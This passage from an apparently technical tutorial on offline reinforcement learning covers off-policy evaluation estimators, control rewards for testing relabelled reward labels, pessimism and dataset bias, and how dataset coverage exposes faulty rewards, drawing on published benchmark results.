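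On D1 it might not, because the value of the missing action "back" is arbitrary. If a network generalises a value of 1 from "finish" to "back", the looping policy appears to be worth 0.9, the same as the best policy. FQE can also fail when the data are adequate. It requires choosing a network architecture and a learning rate, and Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* that it often diverges on policies trained with CQL.

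**Doubly robust estimation** combines the two. It takes a fitted Q and uses weighted trajectories to correct it. Starting from the end of each trajectory, where the estimate is 0, it works backwards with

V_DR(sₜ) = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ [rₜ + γV_DR(sₜ₊₁) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

where ρₜ is the ratio π/b for that step and V̂ is the average of Q̂ over the policy's actions. The bracket is the amount by which the logged result differed from the prediction.

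If a faulty fit on D1 gives "finish" a value of 0.8 instead of 1, FQE estimates the return of "go, finish" as 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. In a successful trajectory, the correction at M is 0.2, which raises the value there to 1. The estimate at S then becomes 0.72 + 1.67 × (0.9 − 0.72) = 1.02. A "quit" trajectory has a ratio of 0, so its estimate stays at 0.72. The average is 0.6 × 1.02 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.9, the correct return. If Q̂ had been right, the bracketed terms would all have been zero and errors in the ratios would not have mattered.

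The estimate is therefore right on average if either the ratios or the values are right. This isn't guaranteed if both are wrong, and actions missing from the dataset tend to make both wrong. The estimate still multiplies the ratios along the trajectory, so its variance can remain large when the fitted values are poor.

With any of these methods, the best way to estimate the uncertainty of Δ is to resample whole trajectories and recompute both policies' estimates on each resample, because some errors then affect both estimates alike and cancel. The evaluator should also compare the two policies' coverage, since the relabelled policy's estimate is less reliable if it departs further from the logged data than the original policy does.

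### Choosing among estimators

FQE and its relatives are supposed to help choose a learner's hyperparameters, but they have hyperparameters of their own, and somebody has to choose those as well. The natural approach is to check how closely each candidate value function satisfies

Q(s, a) = r + γQ(s′, π)

on the data, where Q(s′, π) is the average of Q over the policy's actions in s′. Squaring the errors is misleading when transitions are random. Suppose an action leads with equal chance to states worth 0 and 1, with no reward and almost no discounting. Its correct value is 0.5, yet each logged transition shows an error of 0.5, so the correct function gets a mean squared error of 0.25.

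Liu and colleagues propose a selector, LSTD-Tournament, that averages the errors before taking their size. For the correct function, the errors average to zero under any weighting that depends only on the state and action. The selector uses the candidates themselves as weights and gives candidate i the loss

maxₖ | mean of Qₖ(s, a) × [Qᵢ(s, a) − r − γQᵢ(s′, π)] |

The method then picks the candidate with the smallest loss. The guarantee assumes that one of the candidates is correct. The formula contains r, so using relabelled rewards would select the best estimator of the relabelled return instead of the original task return.

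To test selectors, Liu and colleagues built a protocol in which the true answer is known. Each test specifies a true environment, a list of candidate environments, a logging policy with a sample size, and a set of policies to evaluate. The candidates' value functions come from direct simulation, which avoids the instability of FQE. A selector uses the logged data to pick a candidate. Its error is the difference between that candidate's predicted return and the true return, averaged over the policies.

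Liu and colleagues tried this on Hopper with 15 levels of gravity, 15 levels of noise and logs of 3,200 transitions. LSTD-Tournament was reliable throughout. Some selectors beat it in particular environments but failed badly in others. One of these, which scores each candidate by how well it predicts the next state, did poorly when noise was high. They expected selectors with access to the full environment models to do better than LSTD-Tournament and were surprised that these generally did not.

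One test varied only the dataset, mixing data from the evaluated policy with data from a very different one while keeping the evaluated policy and the candidate estimators fixed. Most methods for selecting an estimator became less accurate as the share of the evaluated policy's own data fell. When a relabelled policy departs from the logged behaviour, both the estimate and the choice of estimator are therefore less trustworthy.

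All of this evidence comes from one simulated robot. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives broader but less encouraging evidence. On 10 hyperparameter-tuning tasks, it counts how often each method's estimates had a strong and statistically significant correlation with the true returns. The count was 6 for the paper's own method, TOReL, 4 for FQE, 1 for importance sampling, 1 for doubly robust estimation and 0 for DualDICE, which estimates ratios of visit frequencies. Off-policy estimates seem good enough to detect a policy that performs very badly, but they are weak evidence for a small difference between two policies.

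### Does agreement between rewards predict the return?

The running example suggests that correlating the new rewards with the original ones, transition by transition, won't work, although it takes much less work than any of this. On D2, the naive bonus has a correlation of 0.85 with the original reward, yet it makes looping the best policy. Shaping has a correlation of 0.44 with Φ(M) = 0.5 and −0.47 with Φ(M) = 1.2, and neither changes the best policy.

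Rajaram and colleagues report both measures on real preference data. They took human comparisons between trajectories from six benchmark datasets and reversed 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of them to imitate careless labelling. Three reward models learned from these comparisons and labelled the full datasets. Preference Transformer (PT) fits the Bradley–Terry model. PT+ADT is the same model but ignores the comparisons it fits worst. SARA, their own method, rewards behaviour for resembling the preferred trajectories as a group. The same offline learner then trained on each set of labels. These are the results for Hopper's medium-expert data with no reversed comparisons:

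| Rewards | Correlation with true rewards | Policy's return |
|---|---|---|
| PT | −0.09 | 89.6 |
| PT+ADT | 0.14 | 71.3 |
| SARA | 0.55 | 80.5 |
| True rewards | 1 | 80.8 |

The labels with a slightly negative correlation produced the highest return, above that of the true rewards. Rajaram and colleagues suggest that good preference-based rewards can be better for learning than the environment's own when much of the data comes from experts. The labels may instead hardly matter on such data. Training on zero or random rewards would test this. The order could also be due to chance, given eight seeds and standard deviations between 28 and 48.

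In the full results, SARA's rewards had a higher correlation than those of both PT and PT+ADT in all 24 combinations of dataset and error rate. Its policies had higher returns than PT's in 16 combinations and PT+ADT's in 18. SARA also differs from these methods in other ways, so the apparent moderate relationship between correlation and returns may have another cause. PT and PT+ADT are much more alike, and between those two, the rewards with the higher correlation gave the better policy in only 13 of 24 cases, which is close to chance.

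Correlation can still help find errors, since a strongly negative value that shaping doesn't explain is worth investigating. But it is a poor way to predict Δ, because it ignores how shaping terms cancel along a trajectory and, like a held-out error, reflects the logged behaviour instead of the trained policy's.

### When nobody logged the original reward

Often there is no original reward to train on or to use in an estimator. If rollouts are possible, the policy can still be scored by the task's outcome, as Zhang and colleagues did, but there is no π_orig to compare it with. A reasonable substitute is a policy trained on the recorded outcomes, with a reward of 1 on the last transition of each success and 0 elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues had outcome labels for 400 trajectories from their four tasks, so they could probably have included this comparison. It would have shown whether dense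 labels from a reward model are better than the sparse labels already available from the log.

The off-policy estimators can also use the same outcome reward. The logging policy's average return, which can be computed from the log without any training, serves as a baseline and is 0.54 in D1 and 0.57 in D2. A relabelled policy that can't beat this baseline is of little use, however high its relabelled return.

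If the log has no outcomes either, people can score a random sample of held-out trajectories by the original criterion, without seeing the relabelled rewards. Importance sampling then uses only the scored trajectories. If failures are rare, they can score more of the trajectories with large importance weights, as long as the estimate corrects for the uneven sampling.

When even this is too expensive, one can estimate how often the new policy would visit each part of the state space, since that calculation needs no rewards. Given the visit shares d^π, the return under any per-step reward is

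J(π) = (1 / (1 − γ)) Σ d^π(s, a) r(s, a)

If experts can agree only on a range for each reward, calculating the return with the lowest values and then the highest gives a range for the return. For Δ, both terms should use the same rewards, because a change in an uncertain reward affects both policies. In the running example, the looping policy never reaches G, so someone who knew only that reaching G is good and that nothing else matters could reject it from its visits alone.

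A second reward model is a poorer substitute because it may share the first one's errors. If it is the only measure available, the evaluator should report the result as a return under that model and treat the original criterion as untested.

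## Control rewards: finding out whether the reward labels matter

Many offline learners do well on some datasets even with worthless rewards, so a high score by the original criterion does not prove that the relabelled rewards were good. To check, the evaluator trains the same learner on control rewards, which are deliberately uninformative or wrong, and scores the resulting policies by the same criterion. If they do as well as the policy trained on the relabelled rewards, the new labels made no measurable difference.

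The preference experiments of Shin and colleagues show how a control can change the interpretation of a score. On a scale where a random policy gets 0 and a policy trained on the true rewards gets 100, rewards learned with ensemble disagreement scored 93.6 on Hopper-Medium and 86.4 on Maze2D-Medium. Giving every transition the same reward scored about 104 on Hopper-Medium and −16 on Maze2D-Medium. The learned rewards were therefore very useful in the maze but slightly worse than a constant reward on Hopper, even though their Hopper score was higher.

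### The controls

Four control rewards are common:

- zero on every transition
- the dataset's average reward on every transition
- a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each transition
- the original reward with its sign reversed

If the log has no original reward, the evaluator can average and negate the relabelled reward instead. Behaviour cloning, which ignores rewards, is another useful baseline.

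The table gives the original return in the running example for a learner that finds the best in-support policy for each reward.

| Training reward | D1 | D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Naive bonus | 0.9 | 0 |
| Dataset average | 0.9 | 0 |
| Random | 0.9 | 0 |
| Negated | 0 | 0 |
| Zero | any policy | any policy |
| None (behaviour cloning) | 0.54 | 0.58 |

On D1, the naive bonus matches the original reward, but so do the average and random rewards. These are positive on every or nearly every step, which favours long trajectories, and the longest trajectory in D1 happens to be the successful one. In D2, the learner can go back and forth forever, so the same rewards make looping the best policy.

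When all rewards are zero, every policy has the same return, so the result depends on the learner. A learner that subtracts 1/√(1 + n) for a state-action pair logged n times would quit on D1, because quitting incurs one penalty of 0.16, while going and then finishing incurs a total of 0.24.

The control runs need the same transitions, preprocessing and tuning budget as the relabelled run. However, preprocessing can spoil a control. Subtracting the mean turns the average-reward control into the zero-reward control, and dividing by the standard deviation is impossible when all rewards are equal. Some learners are also sensitive to the size of the rewards. Shuffling the relabelled rewards among the transitions gives a control with the same mean and spread.

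### Information in the length of a trajectory

A constant reward can still contain information about the task, as Shin and colleagues explain using Advantage-Weighted Regression (AWR). This learner imitates the logged actions, giving each one the weight

exp((R − V(s)) / β)

where R is the logged return from that step onwards, V(s) is the average return from state s, and β sets how strongly returns affect the weights. If all rewards are zero, every weight is 1 and AWR is identical to behaviour cloning. A constant reward gives the same result if all trajectories from a state are equally long. If some end earlier, a positive constant gives more weight to the longer ones and a negative constant to the shorter ones.

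In D1, the logged action is "go" 60% of the time. With a reward of 1 on every step and β = 1, the returns from S are 1.9 for going and 1 for quitting, and AWR takes "go" 79% of the time. With a reward of −1, it takes "go" 38% of the time. Neither reward depends on the goal, but where trajectories end is enough to move the policy towards or away from it.

### Which benchmarks need their rewards

Shin and colleagues applied the zero and average controls to 17 datasets from D4RL. They trained four offline learners (AWR, BCQ, BEAR and CQL) and averaged three seeds for each result. To summarise the loss from worthless rewards, they defined a degradation percentage:

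100% × max(J_true − max(J_avg, J_zero, J_random), 0) / (J_true − min(J_avg, J_zero, J_random))

They used only datasets above 20% for their main tests of learned rewards. These are some of the results for AWR:

| Dataset | True | Zero | Average | "Random" | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-Medium | 134.6 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |
| Traffic merging | 160.3 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 117.0 | 57.7% |
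| HalfCheetah, random data | 11.0 | −48.3 | −49.4 | −285.8 | 20.0% |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4096.0 | 3898.3 | 3984.4 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
| Hopper, medium | 1152.1 | 963.6 | 1192.8 | 18.3 | 0% |
| Kitchen, complete | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 25.0% |
| Kitchen, mixed | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 16.7% |

Using the average reward instead of the true rewards lowers the score from 134.6 to 30.5 on Maze2D-Medium, but raises it slightly on Hopper-Medium, from 1152.1 to 1192.8. Shin and colleagues conclude that rewards matter most when the data are random or come from many tasks, and matter little when all the data come from experts.

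The paper does not define the "random" column. Its value is −285.8 for all four learners on all five HalfCheetah datasets. Policies trained on random reward labels would not score exactly the same on such different data, so the column almost certainly gives the score of a policy that acts at random. The experiment therefore tested only two control rewards. On Maze2D-Medium, acting at random scored higher than training on either one.

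Some of the Kitchen rows do not match the formula. For the complete dataset, the printed scores give a degradation of 0% rather than the printed 25%. Rounding could explain this difference, for example if the true-reward and zero-reward scores were 0.34 and 0.255. Rounding cannot explain the 16.7% printed for the mixed dataset, where the average reward scored higher than the true reward and the formula therefore gives 0%. Either that percentage or the printed score of 0.5 must be wrong. Shin and colleagues included the complete dataset in their main tests, but the evidence that it needs a good reward is weak.

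The threshold is also less precise than it looks. An earlier version of the work, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), divided by the size of the true score and used a threshold of 25%. HalfCheetah's random data then had a degradation of 539%, because its true score of 11.0 is close to zero. The newer denominator avoids this problem, but the unrounded result is 19.98%, just below the new threshold. Both versions selected the same five datasets.

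The results for the other learners show that the degradation depends on both the dataset and the learner. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, which mixes the behaviour of many policies, AWR scored 4138 with the true rewards and 3830 with zeros, while CQL's score fell from 5603 to −512. BEAR did not degrade on Maze2D-Medium, but only because it also did badly with the true rewards (18.6, against 29.8 with the average reward). An evaluator therefore can't rely on an earlier result about whether a benchmark "needs rewards" if it came from a different learner.

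### How pessimism can replace a reward

Imitation explains why worthless rewards do no harm on expert data, but not how a learner can do much better than the logged behaviour without a useful reward. Li and colleagues attribute this to what they call a survival instinct, a tendency to stay within the data over the long run.

The low values that a pessimistic learner gives to missing actions spread backwards through its estimates, so a logged action also gets a low value if it leads somewhere the data run out. In effect, the learner solves a constrained problem:

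maximise J̃(π) subject to Σₜ γᵗ Pr(π takes a missing state–action pair at step t) = 0

The reward only decides which of the remaining policies the learner picks, so it hardly matters when all of them are good.

If the 40 "quit" trajectories were removed from D1, the only in-support policy left would be "go, finish", so a sufficiently pessimistic learner would choose it under any reward. The labels affect how pessimistic the learner must be. With negated rewards, "finish" is worth −1, so a learner that values missing actions at 0 would prefer "back". A learner that values them at −10, the lowest possible return when rewards are at least −1, would still choose "finish".

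The proof considers every reward function that agrees with the labels on the data but may differ elsewhere. Li and colleagues show that several pessimistic learners do nearly as well as possible under all of these functions. One such function gives a large penalty for each state-action pair missing from the data, so a policy that often left the data would do badly under it. The learned policy must therefore rarely leave the data.

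The argument also depends on the data. Li and colleagues call a dataset 1/ε-positively biased for a set of rewards if, for every reward in the set, the best in-support policy loses at most ε in true return compared with the optimal policy. The definition also allows for policies that are only nearly optimal or that occasionally leave the data's support. A learner that solves the constrained problem to within ι then loses at most ε plus a term of order ι. The theory assumes that the data cover the policy that is optimal under the true reward, and it does not account for the difficulty of numerical optimisation.

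Data from the optimal policy alone are perfectly biased in this sense. So are data in which longer trajectories are always closer to optimal, which often happens when people stop a robot before it does damage. Li and colleagues show this in a grid where an agent has to reach a key and avoid lava. Logged trajectories end when they touch lava, while an agent that reaches the key can stay there. A pessimistic learner reached the key when trained with zero, random or negated rewards. Behaviour cloning failed, because copying logged actions one at a time can still lead to a place where the log stops.

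### Where wrong rewards worked and failed

To test the theory, Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five learners. Two of these, ATAC and PSPI, are provably pessimistic. The others were the popular IQL and CQL, and the decision transformer, which predicts actions from a requested return. The main experiments covered 15 D4RL datasets and 15 tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark with a simulated robot arm. Each result averages ten seeds with 50 test episodes per seed.

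Episodes in Hopper and Walker2d (a two-legged robot) end when the robot falls. The researchers removed these final transitions from the wrong-reward datasets because a robot could otherwise stay within the data by falling over. The wrong-reward runs therefore differ from the ordinary true-reward runs in both their rewards and their lack of falls. A further run with true rewards and no falls separates the two effects.

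| Dataset and learner | True | True, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium, ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper medium, CQL | 85.0 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| Hopper medium-replay, ATAC | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Hopper random, ATAC | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Walker2d medium, CQL | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
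| HalfCheetah medium, CQL | 57.2 | same data | 43.2 | 43.5 | 42.7 |

On Hopper's medium data, where longer episodes have higher scores, ATAC did at least as well with worthless rewards as with the true ones. Behaviour cloning scored 53.3 there, so beating it by 40 points does not show that the labels helped. On the medium-replay data there are many ways to avoid falling, some much better than others, and ATAC needed the true rewards to find a good one. HalfCheetah episodes all have the same length, so length cannot distinguish good policies from bad ones. With wrong rewards, ATAC mostly did no better than imitation on HalfCheetah, except on the expert data.

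The column with falls removed changes the interpretation of two other rows. On Walker2d's medium data, CQL fails even with the true rewards once the falls are removed, so its failure without the true rewards is no evidence about whether the labels matter. On Hopper's random data, ATAC's score quadruples with zero rewards, but most of that gain comes from removing the falls.

On Meta-World, ATAC and PSPI with wrong rewards generally matched or beat behaviour cloning. This was partly because Li and colleagues marked each success as a final state and each failure as a time-out after 500 steps, so a pessimistic learner treats whatever follows a failure as bad. In the original environment every trajectory lasts 500 steps, and they note that such data would not generally have a positive bias.

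The effect of wrong rewards on CQL varied greatly between tasks. CQL closed a drawer 91% of the time with the true rewards and at least 96% of the time with each type of wrong reward. It opened a door 82% of the time with the true rewards, but only between 0% and 12% of the time with wrong ones. The gap on the door task was smaller with a larger network, which succeeded 47% of the time with the true rewards and 38% with negated ones.

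The wrong-reward policies also had some indirect help from the true reward. For every learner except the decision transformer, Li and colleagues chose among four settings that affect the degree of pessimism, separately for each dataset and reward, by running trial policies and comparing their true scores. The controls are therefore a fair comparison for a relabelling tuned in the same way, but someone without access to the true score might not match their results. Tuning used two seeds per setting, which was not always enough to estimate performance reliably. On Hopper's medium-expert data, PSPI with random rewards averaged 101.1 during tuning and 58.8 over ten new seeds.

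### Estimating the bias of a dataset

Li and colleagues suggest turning the control scores into an estimate of the data's positive bias:

Ĵ\* / max(Ĵ\* − min(J_zero, J_random, J_negated), 0)

The estimate is Ĵ\* divided by the gap between Ĵ\* and the worst control's score, where Ĵ\* approximates the best possible return. If Ĵ\* is 100, roughly an expert's score on D4RL, then ATAC's worst control score of 91.5 on Hopper's medium data gives 100/(100 − 91.5) ≈ 11.8. On the medium-replay data, the worst control scored 48.1, which gives 1.9. If the worst control reaches Ĵ\*, the estimate is infinite.

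The estimate is most useful for ranking datasets scored on the same scale with the same learner. CQL's worst control on Hopper's medium data scored 36.9, which lowers the estimate from 11.8 to 1.6. Adding 100 to every score would raise ATAC's estimate to 23.5 without changing the policies. The formula also magnifies small differences between high scores, since worst scores of 95 and 99 give estimates of 20 and 100. The three controls are only a sample of all possible wrong rewards, so another relabelling could do worse.

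### Choosing datasets that can test labels

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) cites both sets of control results as the reason for building new datasets instead of relying on D4RL. Some of the new data come from the training history of online learners and some from expert policies with added noise. The paper's method, LiRE, sorts short segments into ranked lists by repeated comparisons and fits a reward model to the rankings.

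On a task where a robot arm closes a box, training on the true rewards gave a success rate of 93%. With 500 comparisons, a standard reward model gave 10% and LiRE gave 52%. With 1,000 comparisons, they gave 17% and 89%. The policies were trained by the same learner on the same transitions, so differences this large show that the labels matter on this task. Opening a drawer is a less useful test because the true rewards, the standard model and LiRE all gave between 98% and 100%. Either both reward models were accurate or almost any reward would do, and these scores can't distinguish the two.

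Later D4RL results still need controls. In Rajaram and colleagues' 2025 comparison on Hopper's medium-expert data, the labels that produced the best policy were slightly negatively correlated with the true rewards. ATAC scored between 90 and 106 on that dataset with worthless rewards and 104 with the true ones, so label quality may have little to do with the 2025 result. But that comparison used a different learner, and only controls run with that learner would settle the question. Any learner newer than the ones tested here also needs its own controls.

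### Reading the results

The evaluator now has scores for the original reward, the relabelled reward and the controls. "High" and "low" in this table are relative to what a good policy can achieve on the task.

| Original | Relabelled | Best control | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | low | The labels matter and the new ones work |
| high | low | low | The new labels lack the information the learner needs |
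| high | low | high | The new labels are actively harmful |
| high | high | high | This dataset and learner cannot test the labels |
| low | high | low | The new labels are easier to learn from |
| low | low | high | The learner handles real rewards badly, or the runs differ in some other way |
| low | low | low | The data or the learner are inadequate |

In the last case, behaviour cloning helps to distinguish between the two explanations. If it scores well, the data contain good behaviour and the problem is the learner.

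For results between these extremes, one can compute the share of the possible improvement that the new labels achieve:

(J_rel − J_control) / (J_orig − J_control)

where J_control is the score of the best control. On Maze2D-Medium, the learned rewards of Shin and colleagues scored about 122, so the share is (122 − 34.5) / (134.6 − 34.5) ≈ 0.88. On Hopper-Medium the denominator is negative, and the share has no useful meaning. It is also unreliable when the denominator is small compared with the variation between seeds.

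Disagreement between the controls is also informative. CQL scored 969 on Hopper's random data with the true rewards, 512 with the average reward and 11 with zeros. The average reward is a positive constant, which rewards staying upright, so much of the true reward's contribution there may be an incentive to survive. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, Li and colleagues found that CQL scored 75 with the true rewards, 81 with zeros and 42 with negated ones. CQL did not need good labels there, though bad ones could still lower its score. A relabelled score near 75 would therefore rule out labels as misleading as the negated ones, but it would be weak evidence of anything more.

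When policies trained on the relabelled reward and on the control rewards tie at a high score, the relabelled policy may still be usable. The evaluator should report that policy as good and the labels as untested. Claiming a tie requires the same statistical care as claiming that relabelling did no harm, because a comparison with only three seeds can easily miss a real difference. After a tie, evidence for the labels has to come from the earlier checks on held-out trajectories, potential-based form and known outcomes, or from a dataset on which the controls fail.

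A tie also means the data largely determine the behaviour. Li and colleagues warn that if the data have an unwanted bias, such as a social bias, relabelling cannot easily correct it. It is also unsafe to reuse labels that passed only because of a tie. The naive bonus ties with the average reward on D1 but fails once the log also contains D2's backtracking trajectories.

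## Sensitivity to dataset coverage

The scores and control runs so far come from one dataset. A relabelling that passes on that dataset can fail once someone adds data from another hospital, operator or robot, because the new data may contain actions that let a policy exploit a faulty label. The remaining check is to repeat the comparison between original and relabelled rewards on several versions of the dataset.

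### More data in the running example

D2 contains everything in D1 plus 20 trajectories that go back to the start before finishing. The table gives the original return of the best in-support policy for each training reward.

| Training reward | D1 | D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shaping with Φ(M) = 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Naive bonus | 0.9 | 0 |

The naive bonus fails only on D2, because looping requires "back", which only D2 contains. The transitions that the two datasets share have the same labels in both, so the fault was already in D1's labels but had no visible effect there.

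Adding data never removes an in-support policy, so the best available original return and the best available relabelled return can only rise or stay the same. But the *original* return of the policy that maximises the *relabelled* return can fall. With the naive bonus, the best relabelled return rises from 1.4 to 2.63 between D1 and D2, while the original return of the policy that earns it falls from 0.9 to 0. A potential-based change doesn't alter which in-support policies are best on any given dataset.

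A pessimistic learner may fail only when the dataset has more trajectories than D2. Suppose it subtracts 1/√(1 + n) from the reward of a pair logged n times. On D2 it values finishing at 1.20 and looping at 1.07, so it finishes. Adding backtracking trajectories of the same kind makes "back" less uncertain, and at 26 of them the learner switches to looping, so an evaluator who stopped at 25 would have missed the failure.

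### Crossing rewards with coverage

The smallest useful experiment has four cells: two rewards, each on a narrow and a wide dataset. On each dataset D, the evaluator repeats the matched comparison and records the gap Δ(D) between the relabelled and original policies. The interaction is the amount by which this gap moves:

Δ(wide) − Δ(narrow)

It is −0.9 for the naive bonus and 0 for the shaping term.

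An interaction is harder to measure than a single gap because it combines four noisy averages instead of two. If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation σ and each cell has n seeds, the standard error is σ√(2/n) for one gap and 2σ/√n for the interaction. Measuring the interaction as precisely as a gap therefore takes twice as many seeds per cell and four times as many runs in total. With σ = 10 and five seeds per cell, an interaction smaller than about 18 points could easily be noise. Three or more levels of coverage are better than two because a policy can change abruptly, as it did at the 26th trajectory.

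If the relabelled policy falls further behind as coverage grows, the likely cause is a wrong label that did no harm when the data was narrow. If it catches up, the labels are probably adequate but hard to learn from with little data. A gap near zero is little evidence that the labels are adequate when both policies fail.

When nobody can run the policies, a coverage test should vary only the training data and keep the off-policy evaluation data fixed. Otherwise the gap may change only because the evaluation has become less accurate, as it did when Liu and colleagues varied coverage.

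No way of subsampling a log can recover actions that nobody took. D1 contains no "back" transitions, so no subset of it would expose the fault in the naive bonus. Finding that fault takes new trajectories, a simulator or some knowledge of the task. For example, an evaluator who knows that "back" leads from M to S could add such transitions to a test copy of D1.

### Ways to vary the data

There are several ways to make the versions, and they test different things:

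- **Random subsets of whole trajectories** mainly test the amount of data. They can also lose rare actions by chance: a random tenth of D2 has about a 10% chance of containing no "back".
- **Dropping a behaviour policy**, or another source, tests dependence on that source's habits. Dropping the backtracking trajectories turns D2 into D1.
- **Dropping a region of states** tests whether the result depends on behaviour there. The learner must treat the cut as missing data, because treating it as the end of an episode would change the task.
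- **Changing the share of successes** tests whether the labels work only when most of the data are already good.
- **Changing the share of labelled transitions** tests the reward model, provided that the unlabelled transitions stay in the dataset.

Diversity and size usually grow together, so an experiment that varies diversity should hold size fixed. The difference between D1 and D2 comes from "back", not from D2's larger size (240 transitions against 160). A version of D1 with 90 "go, finish" trajectories and 60 "quit" trajectories also has 240 transitions, and its best in-support policy under the naive bonus still finishes. Size should be matched by the number of transitions, not trajectories, because trajectories can differ greatly in length.

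*Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (2025) varies both the number of training targets and the number of recorded learning histories per target, which separates the effect of breadth from that of repetition. Scores rose with both. In the more complex environments, the reinforcement learning methods did almost as well without several histories per target once there were enough targets.

### Measuring coverage

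The simplest measure of coverage is the number of distinct state–action pairs in a dataset. Van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025), in *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, divide this number by the number in a reference dataset and call the result SACo, for state–action coverage. With D1 as the reference, D2 has a SACo of 4/3. SACo weights every pair equally, so it doesn't distinguish a useful new action from one that makes a bad label exploitable. With continuous states, nearly every pair is distinct, so the count measures little more than the size of the dataset. Grouping similar states helps, but the result then depends on how coarse the groups are.

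The concentrability coefficient from the first section is a density ratio that measures how well the data cover a policy. Over steps before the end of the task, the ratio for "go, finish" is 1.40 on D1 and 1.42 on D2. For the looping policy, it is infinite on D1 and 5.7 on D2. The extra trajectories therefore hardly changed the coverage of the good policy, but they made the bad one available to the learner. The ratio is worth computing for both the original and the relabelled policy. On a real task, either policy's visits have to be estimated, and the estimates are least reliable where the data are thin.

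For continuous actions, one can measure the distance from a proposed action to its nearest neighbours in the dataset. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives code for this score and warns that real systems need coverage conditioned on the state. An action may be common in the dataset but never occur in the current state. Distances also depend on how one scales or encodes the states and actions.

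### Zero labels on seven combinations of data

The most informative published comparison comes from Yu and colleagues, whose method, unlabelled data sharing (UDS), gives every unlabelled transition the lowest possible reward, set to 0. Suppose that a share f(s, a) of the copies of a pair have their true reward. The average label for the pair is then

f(s, a) × r(s, a)

If f is the same everywhere, as when somebody labels a random sample of the log, UDS only rescales the reward and the best policy stays the same. When f varies, the ranking of actions can change. An action worth 1 with half its copies labelled has an average label of 0.5, so it ranks below an action worth 0.6 with all its copies labelled.

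Yu and colleagues bound the return of the learned policy π from below by

J(β) − reward bias − sampling error + policy improvement

where β is the average behaviour in the combined data. The reward bias is

(1 / (1 − γ)) × Σ [d^β(s, a) − d^π(s, a)] × (1 − f(s, a)) × r(s, a)

with d^β and d^π the visit shares of the two policies. A rewarded pair that π visits more often than β does makes this term smaller, which partly offsets the damage. A learned reward model lacks this property because it can overestimate rewards.

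The sampling error falls as data accumulate and grows with 1/(1 − γ)², while the reward bias grows only with 1/(1 − γ). Yu and colleagues therefore argue that adding unlabelled data is more worthwhile in long tasks. Their example needs far more data, though, because removing one factor of 1/(1 − γ) from the sampling error takes (1/(1 − γ))² times as much data in each state, or 10,000 times as much at γ = 0.99. The theory also assumes that every state–action pair occurs in the data, so it doesn't cover missing actions.

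The experiments used Hopper, with 10,000 labelled transitions and about a million unlabelled ones. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy. Each score is an average over ten seeds.

| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled only | All data, true rewards | All data, zero labels | Effect of the data | Effect of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 86.1 | 78.8 | +9.0 | −7.3 |
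| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.6 | 64.8 | −12.5 | +0.2 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 112.3 | 108.4 | +35.2 | −3.9 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 38.9 | 9.9 | +10.2 | −29.0 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 107.5 | 106.7 | +78.8 | −0.8 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 69.8 | 47.1 | +60.2 | −22.7 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 102.8 | 95.9 | +93.2 | −6.9 |

The last two columns separate the effect of the extra transitions from the effect of the wrong labels. With medium labelled data, zero labels lowered performance by 29.0 points when the unlabelled data were random and by 0.8 when they were expert. The amount of data was the same in both cases, so the interaction of 28.2 points isn't due to dataset size. Random data cover more actions than expert data, but they are also of lower quality, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of coverage.

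The zero labels caused only small losses on expert data because almost all the behaviour in it was good, as in the control experiments of Li and colleagues. If anything, the labels were least accurate on this data, because experts earn the highest rewards.

In the second row, UDS scored 12.3 points lower than the labelled-only policy, but so did training on the same data with the true rewards. This means the medium data caused the loss, although comparing UDS only with the labelled-only policy would make UDS look responsible.

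Yu and colleagues also tested a reweighted form, CDS+UDS, sometimes called CUDS. It uses an unlabelled transition only if the transition's conservative value estimate exceeds a chosen percentile of the estimates for the labelled data. CUDS beat plain UDS in six of the seven cases and raised the score from 9.9 to 33.2 with medium labelled and random unlabelled data. It did not always reduce the score lost by not using true rewards. With random labelled and medium unlabelled data, CUDS scored 63.5, while the same selection method with true rewards scored 92.3.

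The size of the unlabelled dataset alone can greatly change the effect of zero labels. With 10,000 random labelled transitions and expert unlabelled data, zero labels lowered the score by 61.9 points with 10,000 unlabelled transitions, 14.5 with 100,000 and 5.8 with a million. If one version of a dataset had been both more diverse and ten times larger than another, nobody could have told which difference mattered.

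The amount of labelled data also matters. With expert labelled data and medium unlabelled data, UDS, which assigns zero reward to unlabelled transitions, scored 64.4, compared with 51.7 for a learned reward model. Doubling the labelled data to 20,000 transitions raised the scores to 99.2 and 96.7, narrowing the gap from 12.7 points to 2.5.

### Changing the share of successes

On four Meta-World tasks, Yu and colleagues filtered the unlabelled data to vary its success rate on the target task. The unfiltered data had a success rate of about 60%.

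| Successes in the unlabelled data | Average success of the UDS policy |
|---|---|
| 5% | 21.4% |
| 50% | 54.3% |
| 60% (unfiltered) | 56.4% |
| 90% | 57.4% |

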